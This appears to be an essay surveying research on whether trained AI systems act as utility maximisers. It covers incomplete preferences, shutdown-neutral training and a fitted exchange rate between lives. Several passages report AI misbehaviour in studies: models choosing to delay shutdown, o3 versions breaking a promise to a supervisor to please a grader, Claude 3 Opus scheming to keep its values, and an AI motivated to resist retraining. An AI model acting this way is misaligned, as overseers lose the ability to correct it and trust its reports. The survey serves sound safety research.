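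The deal may need adjusting. If the restaurant brings anchovy on three nights out of four, accepting every swap would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots once, when the two sign the contract. If David has only a one-in-three chance of losing his veto, his expected average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. If David keeps his veto, the committee will never swap anchovy for pepperoni. It still counts as a maximiser, because one can give those two toppings equal utility, above mushroom.

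Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because a system can do better by filling the gaps in them. They acknowledge that the argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers. If John expects mushroom nearly every night and David expects anchovy, each expects mainly to make sacrifices under an agreement, so they won't sign one.

Thornley replied that the committee ends up worse off only because it judges each swap on its own. A committee that compared whole plans wouldn't refuse both swaps, even without a contract, because another plan is better for both members. It could still choose any of the other three plans. One matches John's utilities, another matches David's, and the third, accepting both swaps, matches the sum of the two. So we can predict that a capable committee won't refuse both swaps, but we can't tell which utility function its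 behaviour will fit until we know how much influence each member has.

These calculations rate every plan by each member's average, so a committee can prefer a certain option to a gamble without preferring it to any of the gamble's possible outcomes. Suppose a committee of two can choose between a certain 2 for each member and a coin toss that gives one member 3 and the other 0. Both members average only 1.5 from the toss, so the committee takes the certain option. But if it already knew how the coin would land, the member due to receive 3 would veto that option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both the independence axiom and a principle that forbids this pattern. A forecaster who knows exactly where the gaps in an agent's preferences are may therefore still not know how it will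 treat risk.

### Why a market may not act like one maximiser

Wentworth's original example of a system that has no utility function but can't be exploited was a financial market. Suppose a small market has two traders with $100 each, and outsiders set the prices. Ann always spends 80% of her wealth on wheat and 20% on oil, and Ben does the reverse. Together they spend $100 on wheat and $100 on oil. Then Ann wins $50 from Ben in a bet. They now spend $130 on wheat and $70 on oil, although their total wealth and the prices are the same.

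Each trader's spending fits a utility function. But if a utility function over the market's total wheat and oil has a single best basket for each budget, it can't fit both of the market's choices. What the market buys depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which someone who sees only the totals can't observe. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single imaginary buyer whose choices match the whole market's.

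If Ann and Ben agreed beforehand to share all gains and losses equally, they would always spend half their money on each good, as a single maximiser could. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that whenever a market lacks a representative agent, someone could in principle earn a fee by arranging such contracts. In real markets, differing beliefs and the cost of writing contracts make this difficult. Without such a contract, a team of AI agents with separate budgets could behave like Ann and Ben, and its spending would depend on which agents had done well recently.

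### Creating gaps on purpose

Thornley hopes designers can use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that pursues goals competently but doesn't resist being switched off. An AI with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent between a shorter and a longer run, and even if it is, a slight improvement to either one will make the AI prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training AI systems to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

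In real use, nearly every action leaves some chance of both an early and a late shutdown. Thornley proves that in such cases, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect when it is likely to be shut down. So a utility function would still predict much of its behaviour, as long as the forecaster knew about this exception.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained two small language models in this way and tested them on tasks such as writing a speech for a mayor. In that task, the model could spend some effort to make a late shutdown more likely, at the price of a slightly worse speech:

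| | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 4 | 9 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Delay shutdown | 3 | 8 | 70% | 6.5 |

A model that maximised its average score would try to delay shutdown, but Thornley's agent wouldn't, because delaying lowers the score for each run length. On 500 such questions, training cut the average probability of choosing to delay from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, delay was the more likely answer on more than half the questions for both models, and afterwards it almost never was. The models had trained only on questions without probabilities, so what they learned carried over to a new kind of choice, but they still fairly often accepted lower scores to delay shutdown.

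Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that there is no upper limit on the gains this neutrality can lead an agent to pass up. If the late scores in the speech task were 900 and 800 instead of 9 and 8, the agent would still not interfere with shutdown, accepting an average of about 362 when it could have had about 561. No exchange rate therefore describes how much the agent will give up to run longer.

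### Goals that always come first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that safe AI must allow for people being unable to rank some options. Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. A shop worker might be unable to rank an answer that saves the shop €10 against one that follows its refund policy. If she has to choose, she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look less than fully rational to an AI that is trying to learn what she wants. A system that gave each answer a single utility might also conclude that she values the two equally, and wrongly expect an extra euro to decide her choice.

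For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose lexically ordered preferences, which work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A robot ordered to shut down would compare its options first by whether they obey the order, and only then by how much work they get done. It would prefer shutting down with the work unfinished to evading shutdown and doing a million hours of useful work. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of gain on a lower priority can outweigh a loss on a higher one. The same structure could give a developer's instructions strict priority over a user's.

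Such preferences violate the continuity axiom rather than completeness, and they affect spending in surprising ways when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that put maximising its chance of obeying shutdown orders above all else would spend its whole budget on equipment that raised this chance from 99.99% to 99.991%. Its other work would affect its choices only when two options gave exactly the same chance of obeying. As with the chemical plant's AI, a utility function that gave obedience a very large but finite value would fit nearly all the same choices.

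### A neural network as several agents

A committee can also work without vetoes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a network as a group of agents, each represented by a probability distribution over outcomes. As in the active-predictor model, an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The group's distribution is the weighted geometric mean of its members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one.

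Suppose a network that writes replies has two members with equal weight:

| Reply | First member | Second member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 90% | 93.75% |
| Joke | 9% | 1% | 3.125% |
| Lecture | 1% | 9% | 3.125% |

Joining the group raises each member's average utility from about −0.36 to about −0.32, because the plain answer that both favour becomes more likely. If a member were instead picked at random to give each answer, 90% of answers would still be plain, 5% would be jokes and 5% would be lectures, and each member's average utility would be about −0.45.

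Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains are impossible when there are only two outcomes. If one member gives a joke a 90% chance and the other gives it 60%, the group gives it about 79%, so the member who gave it 90% loses. With three or more outcomes, mutual gains are possible, but for some sets of members, no choice of weights lets everyone gain.

In this model, the group has its own utility function, which is the weighted sum of its members' utilities. The model therefore describes how several goals might combine into one, much as John and David's deal does. An observer can't use it to determine which members a real network contains, because many different sets of members could produce the same combined distribution.

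### Predicting how such an agent spends

Suppose an AI runs a town's budget and has two goals, each with a veto. By the first goal a clinic is worth two playgrounds, and by the second it is worth five. A forecaster who assumed a single maximiser might settle on an exchange rate of three. The two models give different predictions:

| Playgrounds that trade for one clinic | Single maximiser | Two goals with vetoes |
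|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Swaps playgrounds for clinics | Swaps playgrounds for clinics |
| 2.5 | Swaps playgrounds for clinics | Changes nothing |
| 3.5 | Swaps clinics for playgrounds | Changes nothing |
| 6 | Swaps clinics for playgrounds | Swaps clinics for playgrounds |

The forecaster needs a range of exchange rates rather than a single one. The forecaster also needs to know what the town already has, because the AI will keep it whenever the rate is between two and five. If the AI instead chose at random when its goals disagreed, the starting point would matter less, and the forecaster could only give probabilities.

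An agent with a gap like this can miss gains when prices move back and forth. The town could give up five playgrounds for two clinics at a price of 2.5 playgrounds per clinic, then swap the clinics back for seven playgrounds when the price reached 3.5. It would end up two playgrounds ahead, which is better by both goals. An AI that foresaw the price change would accept both trades. If an AI missed such gains, developers who noticed would have a reason to train it to use a single rate, which could be anywhere between two and five.

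An AI that makes many similar trades at changing prices, as when it buys computing time by the hour, will therefore probably come close to using a single exchange rate. There is much less pressure toward a single rate when a decision comes up only once, like the bank's choice of headquarters. The AI with two vetoes won't close the town's only clinic to fund four playgrounds, but it would also turn down a new clinic if building it meant giving up four playgrounds.

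## Trained systems that contain no explicit utility function

The AI that ran the town's budget had its goals written out as exchange rates between clinics and playgrounds. Nobody writes goals like that into the AI agents that companies sell today. Developers train a large neural network in several stages, and its tendencies come from that training. A utility function might still describe what the network does, but developers can't open a file and read that function.

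### Where the numbers come in

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word-fragment in a huge collection of text. It is scored on surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" and the model gave it a 50% chance, the surprise is about 0.69. At 90%, it is about 0.11. Training adjusts the network to lower the average surprise. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a quarrel, and the score does not rank one above the other.

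Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people like, often using a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would choose. Levine lists two newer additions: character training, which shapes the model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning on maths and coding tasks whose results a program can check.

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 four times and answers 408, 398, 408 and 418. A checking program gives the correct answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. The training software then adjusts the network so the steps leading to 408 become more likely and those leading to the other answers less likely. To train an agent, developers let the model write commands, run them and read the results, and reward it if the whole task succeeds.

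This kind of training can only strengthen behavior the model already produces occasionally. If the model finds a solution once in a million attempts on average, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the starting model as one of three ingredients, along with the reward function and the set of prompts. To study the starting model's influence, the researchers prepared models that produced a particular line of text at different rates before this training.

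The rewards are part of the training software. The model that answered 408 does not need to receive its reward of 1 as an input, and the developers can delete the checking program after training without changing any of the model's answers.

### Why a reward need not become a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, bases a well-known argument on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But its training so far hasn't strengthened button-pressing, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to want the button pressed instead.

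Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the robot could come to seek bins, red objects or reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want food and friendship and often use contraception.

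Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or finish the task, but not both. The rubbish robot doesn't meet that definition. Turner's argument covers a common family of methods that directly adjust how likely each action is, but Turner left open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern argued the opposite for a broad range of learning algorithms. Gwern's view is plausible for a system that learns to predict its reward and uses those predictions to pick actions.

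The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it.

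"Reach the end of the level" works well as a utility function for the first agent and predicts its behaviour much better than the reward does. But even this small network didn't contain a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of it had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The part that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward rated a particular location highly.

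### Newer evidence on what training produces

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether a utility function fits such agents when they face choices their training never covered. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them again with a new target. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 mazes for every possible pair from a set of 24 objects.

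Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the gap between two scores determines how often an agent picks the higher one. With a gap of 1, it does so about 73% of the time. If a cross scores 1 more than a ring and a ring scores 1 more than a diamond, the agent should pick the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 24 scores therefore described most of the pattern in the agents' choices across 276 pairs, although no one had built a utility function into the agents or rewarded them for consistency.

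The scores depended on earlier rewards as well as the latest one. Agents kept valuing features of their first target even after a second round of training that never rewarded those features. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences a lot. Predictions of an agent's preferences based only on the last reward function would often have been wrong.

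Unlike maze agents, language models have read about AI training, so they have some idea of what a grader is before anyone grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that left out safety training. They trained some copies of each version on made-up documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and other copies on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

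| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards doing whatever it predicts a grader will reward, even against its developers' wishes. This differs slightly from what Turner argued against, because the experiment doesn't show whether approval is one of the model's goals or a way to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may reason about graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in ordinary conversation. "Please the grader" would be a better first guess than "be honest" at the late model's utility function on this task, but it would be risky to use that guess to predict how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

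The December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training can leave a model's motivations undetermined. Training strengthens motivations according to the behaviour they produce, and very different motivations can produce the same behaviour. A coding model might pass its tests because it wants reward, or because it wants influence later and is going along with training until then. It might also have a "kludge", a bundle of narrower motivations such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reader in another.

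The first two have fairly simple utility functions, and the third may not. An AI with only narrow habits will tend to do badly in an unfamiliar task, so training on varied tasks should favour more general motivations. But developers may use only a few kinds of grading, in which case one narrow motivation for each would be enough. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, concedes that the model leaves out an important factor, which is how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

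### Planning with learned estimates of value

A chess program can have an exact utility function, because the rules define a win. But it can't search to the end of the game from most positions, so it has to estimate how good a position is. Programmers used to write the formulas for these estimates by hand, and AlphaGo learned to estimate the value of positions in Go.

Nobody can write down even the final test of success for an AI that runs a school, because they would have to define a good education in terms of the AI's own picture of the world, which changes as it learns. If they defined it by what the AI's cameras see, the AI would have a reason to keep looking at happy pupils instead of ordering textbooks. This is a reason not to expect explicit maximisers with hand-written goals. An AI that plans is more likely to learn to estimate value from examples and choose the plan with the highest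 estimated value.

If the estimate stays fixed and the planner searches thoroughly, this AI does maximise a utility function, which is the estimate itself, mistakes included. The mistakes matter more as the search gets wider. Suppose an AI compares bridge designs that are all worth 50, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Because the designs are equally good, it will pick the one it overestimates most. On average, it will estimate that design's worth at about 56 if it compares two designs, and at nearly 89 if it compares 10,000.

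Researchers disagree about what an observer would then see. Some expect behaviour that makes little sense, because the AI is pursuing random errors in its estimate. Others reply that an AI that consistently follows a faulty estimate still makes consistent choices, so it would look as if it were competently pursuing a bizarre goal. The second answer seems right if the estimate doesn't change. But if the AI keeps learning from collapsed bridges, its estimate will shift, and a utility function that fitted its earlier choices may not fit later ones.

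So "it wants safe, cheap bridges" could predict this AI's choices well when it picks from a few ordinary designs. The description would predict less well when the AI searches very widely among strange designs, because the observer would also need to know the estimate's errors.

### Values that switch on by context

Shard theory, which Turner and others developed from the argument about reward, starts from the idea that training strengthens particular responses to particular situations. It holds that an agent's values are a collection of these learned influences, called shards, each of which affects decisions more in some contexts than in others. For example, a person may think hard about money when buying a car but hardly at all at a friend's wedding.

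Suppose an AI assistant will pay up to £30 to save its user an hour when booking travel, but only £10 when buying groceries. One week it pays £25 for a faster train that saves an hour, and turns down a £12 delivery that would also have saved an hour. With the slower train and the delivery, the user would have had just as much free time and £13 more. No utility function that depends only on the user's total free time and money, and increases with each, fits both choices.

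A utility function that counts hours on trains separately from hours in shops easily fits the assistant's choices. The distinction is reasonable, because the user may really hate trains. Such a function predicts well as long as the observer knows the contexts in advance and can tell which one applies. That is harder when the assistant orders sandwiches for a train journey, which involves both contexts. If the travel shard is active, the assistant may pay £20 to save an hour, and if the grocery shard is active, it won't. Small changes in wording could then reverse the choice, and a single exchange rate between money and time would be wrong half the time.

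Some AI models behave very differently in different contexts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions one, from Anthropic's research, that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Another example in the essay is harder to interpret. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, sometimes schemed to protect animal welfare when the conversation concerned animals, and sometimes schemed to stay harmless in other conversations. It might have had different values in the two settings. Or it might have cared about both things in both settings, with only one at stake in each conversation, in which case a single utility function could describe its behavior in both. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to put both values at stake in both settings.

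### No fixed goal at the top

A more thorough alternative drops the assumption that an agent has a lasting goal that its other goals serve. Critics of that assumption use the term "wrapper mind" for an agent whose abilities all serve one goal that never changes. People mostly aren't like that. A student may take up chemistry to please a parent, come to love it, and later leave it for music. The three stages need not have served a common deeper goal.

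An AI whose aims change over time could still look like a utility maximiser for a while. Its aims may hardly change during a two-day job, so a utility function that treats them as fixed would predict its choices about as well as it would any other agent's. Over two years, its aims could change so much that the function no longer predicts its choices at all.

A maximiser drops a project when a better one comes along, so changing plans isn't enough to show that an agent has no fixed goal. A better test is how much the agent would give up to prevent a change in its aims. Suppose an AI is working on batteries, and its developers plan to retrain it next month to care about solar panels instead. An AI that only wants better batteries, now and later, expects fewer of them after the retraining, so it has a reason to use resources to prevent it. An AI with no fixed goal may use none, even if it works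 just as hard on batteries today.

Defenders of the utility-function view expect agents with changing aims to make themselves more consistent over time, since each change can waste work done toward the previous aim. But a student who leaves chemistry for music may not regret the switch.

### Too many futures to compare

An agent can't compare every option in detail, whatever it values. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, point out that a shopper choosing from ten goods has 1,024 possible baskets, since each good is either included or not. An American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different items, so even with at most one of each, the number of possible baskets has over 12,000 digits.

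Even with many options, the shopper could consider items one at a time if each had its own fixed value and the shopper could afford them all. But a budget makes the choices depend on one another. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could handle large cases. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, choosing a rational action is, in some cases, at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

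Systems that only behave as if they maximise a utility function still have this problem, because leaving the function out of an AI's code doesn't make the right basket any easier to find. Bossaerts and colleagues call the economists' appeal to "as if" a false defence.

A coarser description can make the problem manageable. A shopper can sort the 40,000 items into ten groups, such as fruit and cleaning products, and consider spending a little, a medium amount or a lot on each. That leaves 59,049 plans, which a computer can compare in a moment. The drawback, as Bales notes, is that a coarse description leaves out some of the world's complexity. An observer who used the same ten groups might predict the fruit budget well but not which apples the shopper will buy.

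Often an approximate answer to the original problem is good enough too. For the simplest version of the shopper's problem, where each item adds a fixed amount of value, known methods quickly find baskets within 1% of the best. For other problems, even getting close seems intractable. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* gives some evidence from animals, which came close to true utility maximisation on problems that were deliberately kept small. The paper predicts that animals will need rules of thumb on much larger problems.

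An AI might also have learned good rules of thumb that let it choose well only in familiar situations. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* challenges this reply, arguing that a process of adaptation would itself need astronomical computing power to guarantee even minimally rational rules. But a courier company in Leeds doesn't need a guarantee that its training method would work in every possible city, and it can test whether the method worked in Leeds by trying the rules there. The result is a better reason to doubt that the same rules would still be good in Venice than to doubt that they are good in Leeds.

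### When to stop thinking

Another response is to treat computing time as one more scarce resource. This idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who used the term "bounded rationality" for theories that include limits on information processing. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of chess. The rules leave nothing to chance, but players are uncertain what will happen because they can't compute the consequences of their moves.

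Suppose an AI plans a day's deliveries, and each minute of planning improves the plan half as much as the minute before. Computing costs £4 a minute.

| Minutes of planning | Expected value of the best plan so far | Cost of computing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50.00 | £0 | £50.00 |
| 1 | £70.00 | £4 | £66.00 |
| 2 | £80.00 | £8 | £72.00 |
| 3 | £85.00 | £12 | £73.00 |
| 4 | £87.50 | £16 | £71.50 |

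The AI should stop planning after three minutes, because a fourth would add £2.50 of value and cost £4. Its plan won't be the best one available, and an observer who ignored the cost of computing would count that as a mistake. An observer who includes the cost can predict how planning time will change. If computing falls to £2 a minute, the AI should plan for four minutes. If the deliveries are worth ten times as much and computing still costs £4 a minute, it should plan for six.

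Working out when to stop also takes time, and so does working out how long to spend on that decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in the same environment. The delivery company might do best with a program that always stops after three minutes. That would be too soon on some days and too late on others, but the time spent working out the right moment each day might outweigh the benefit.

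Resource rationality is a closely related idea. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes formal versions in which an agent weighs expected utility against a cost, such as the effort of thinking or of departing from its usual behaviour. With one standard measure of that cost, the agent's best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(U(a) ÷ c)

where π₀(a) is how often the agent takes action *a* by default, U(a) is the action's utility and c is the price of departing from the default. Suppose a delivery van takes the ring road on 90% of days and the road through town on 10%, and today the town road is better by one unit of utility. If c is 1, the van should take the town road with a probability of only about 23%. If c is 0.25, the probability rises to about 86%.

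An agent like this chooses partly at random, and its choices depend on habit as well as utility. Developers often use the same kind of penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning, to keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Even perfect training would then produce a compromise between maximizing reward and staying close to the starting model.

These theories keep something like a utility maximiser, but they also make it easy to explain away any failure to maximise by assuming that c, the penalty on thinking, was higher at the time. An observer therefore has to estimate c from some choices and hold it fixed when predicting others.

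### The maximiser and the active predictor

The active predictor, the rival model that Levine takes from neuroscience, has limited computing power built in from the start. Instead of updating its beliefs exactly, it picks the closest match from a limited family of beliefs that it can handle. It then looks for the policy with the lowest score on

Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

where both sums run over time. In the first term, g(x) is the probability that the agent's goal distribution gives to an observation x, so the term measures how far the agent expects its observations to fall short of its goal. The second is the information that it expects each observation to give about z, the hidden state of the world.

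Suppose a robot can watch one of two lamps. Its goal distribution gives green light 70% and red light 30%, a mild preference for green. The first lamp is always green. The second is green if a distant door is open and red if it is shut. The robot thinks each is equally likely and has no use for knowing whether the door is open.

| | Expected surprise | Information gained | Score (lower is better) |
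|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp that is always green | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Lamp that shows the state of the door | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The active predictor watches the second lamp. A utility maximiser that cared only about the colours, with the logarithms of those probabilities as its utilities, would watch the first. If the robot preferred green more strongly, say 90% to 10%, the scores would be 0.11 and 0.51, and both models would watch the first lamp. So the two models' predictions differ most when the robot's preference is weak and there is something to learn.

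When information is useful, an active predictor and an exact maximiser will often choose the same actions. Levine describes the active predictor's direct preference for information as a substitute for the planning that exact maximisation requires, and one that takes less computation. It is also less selective, so an active predictor might read a map of a city it will never visit.

An old objection to models like this is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room. The goal distribution partly answers this, because a hungry creature's goals make an empty stomach surprising. The information term gives the creature another reason to leave the room. To test which model fits an AI agent, a researcher could offer to sell it facts it can't use at various prices and count how many it buys.

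### Reading beliefs and goals from behaviour

The claim that a trained system acts as if it maximises expected utility attributes both probabilities and utilities to the system. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine presents, supports attributing probabilities to very competent agents whose goals we know.

Suppose an AI doctor wants only to cure patients. Treatment B cures 40% of everyone. Treatment A works only on carriers of a certain gene, and we want to know how well the AI thinks it works on them. We tell the AI what share of the patients are carriers and watch what it prescribes as we change that share. If it switches from B to A when half of the patients are carriers, then at that point the two treatments must look equally good to it:

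0.5 × (A's cure rate among carriers) = 0.4

So the AI is acting as if A cures 80% of carriers. Nobody had to look inside it.

Richens and Everitt repeat this trick across many changes to the environment, including some that hide information from the agent. They prove that if an agent always does nearly as well as possible, then in almost all cases of the kind they study, we could work out an approximate model of what causes what from its choices. The better the agent does, the more accurate the model. A thermostat does not always do well, because if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by cooling it further. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like that would have to keep track of what each device does.

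The result covers only single decisions that don't alter the circumstances that affect the outcome, so it leaves out long chains of consequences. Richens and Everitt's follow-up with Abel covers agents that pursue goals in several steps. For goals of *n* consecutive steps, the error in each recovered probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of steps roughly halves the error. The recovery works even for agents that usually fail. Neither theorem shows that the agent stores the model in a form that an engineer could find.

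The proof also relies on knowing the goal. Suppose the AI doctor thinks that treatment A cures every carrier, but dislikes its side effects and so values a cure from A at 80% of a cure from B. It will switch at the same point as the AI that thinks A is less effective, because 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 is also 0.4, and the two will prescribe identically. Levine notes that we cannot infer both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

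Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but one of its axioms requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state of the world. This is often reasonable for a £10 prize, but less so for an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain.

When an agent trained on CoinRun runs past a coin in the middle of the level, it might want the coin and wrongly believe that coins are always at the end, or it might not care about coins. A developer who assumes the agent wants the coin will try to correct its beliefs, perhaps by making the coin easier to see, but that won't help if the agent doesn't care about coins.

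## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, then check whether one set of utilities fits the answers. If it does, those utilities should also predict the model's answers to new questions. Researchers disagree about how well this works, whether it works better for more capable models, and whether the answers are closely related to how models behave when doing tasks.

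### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models' choices fit a utility function comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B, by replying with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes because a model's answer can depend on which comes first. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used a program that concentrated on pairs where the model's preference looked close or whose outcomes had come up least often.

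The answers are noisy, and a model might choose the kayak over a horse in eight attempts out of ten. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², and that the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

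where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak averages 2, the horse 1 and $10 averages 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the kayak over the horse 84% of the time, and over the $10 98% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on outcomes about government policies and about saving people or animals. Their fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50% for random guessing.

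Cycles also became rare. In *Utility Engineering*, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This is good evidence of a ranking, but randomly chosen groups of three are a fairly easy test when the outcomes vary so much. A model can consistently rank a kayak above an asteroid impact without being able to make fine distinctions in value.

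### Lotteries and open questions

The gaps between these utilities are inferred from how inconsistently a model chooses between outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between lotteries, and the two need not agree. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable.

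The gap also shrank when models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of wins by individual Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely the model thought each win was. Across models, the gap's correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68, so the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the gap.

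Larger models also seemed to value some situations as a means to others. In 20 short scenarios, the larger the model, the more closely its utilities for two starting situations matched how likely each was to lead to a good ending. The match largely disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

To test whether models use their utilities in open-ended answers, Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. If there are many paintings to choose from, 60% is far better than chance, but predictions based on the utilities could still be wrong nearly 40% of the time. The test also measured only what models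 said they would do.

### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed result concerns exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. They found that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To see how the calculation works, suppose *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. On such a curve, a difference of only 0.7 in utility doubles the exchange rate, so modest errors in the fit can matter a lot.

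Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose that midpoint in every comparison.

Perhaps GPT-4o values the lives equally, and questions that force a choice turn faint associations into apparent preferences. Or perhaps it has learned that neutrality is the proper answer whenever it is an option. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. A better test might offer nine lives in one country or ten in another, with the midpoint still available. A model that valued all lives equally would save the ten. Predicting the model's behavior also depends on which kind of question it will face in use, since an AI that sends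 out ambulances can't choose the midpoint.

Small format changes affect other answers too. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from public opinion surveys and changed only the direction of the answer scale, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries.

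Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation or put the questions after long software-engineering logs. Both findings can be right, because a model can rank the asteroid at the bottom and $500,000 near the top in every language while its ranking of outcomes with similar utilities changes.

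### Which option comes first

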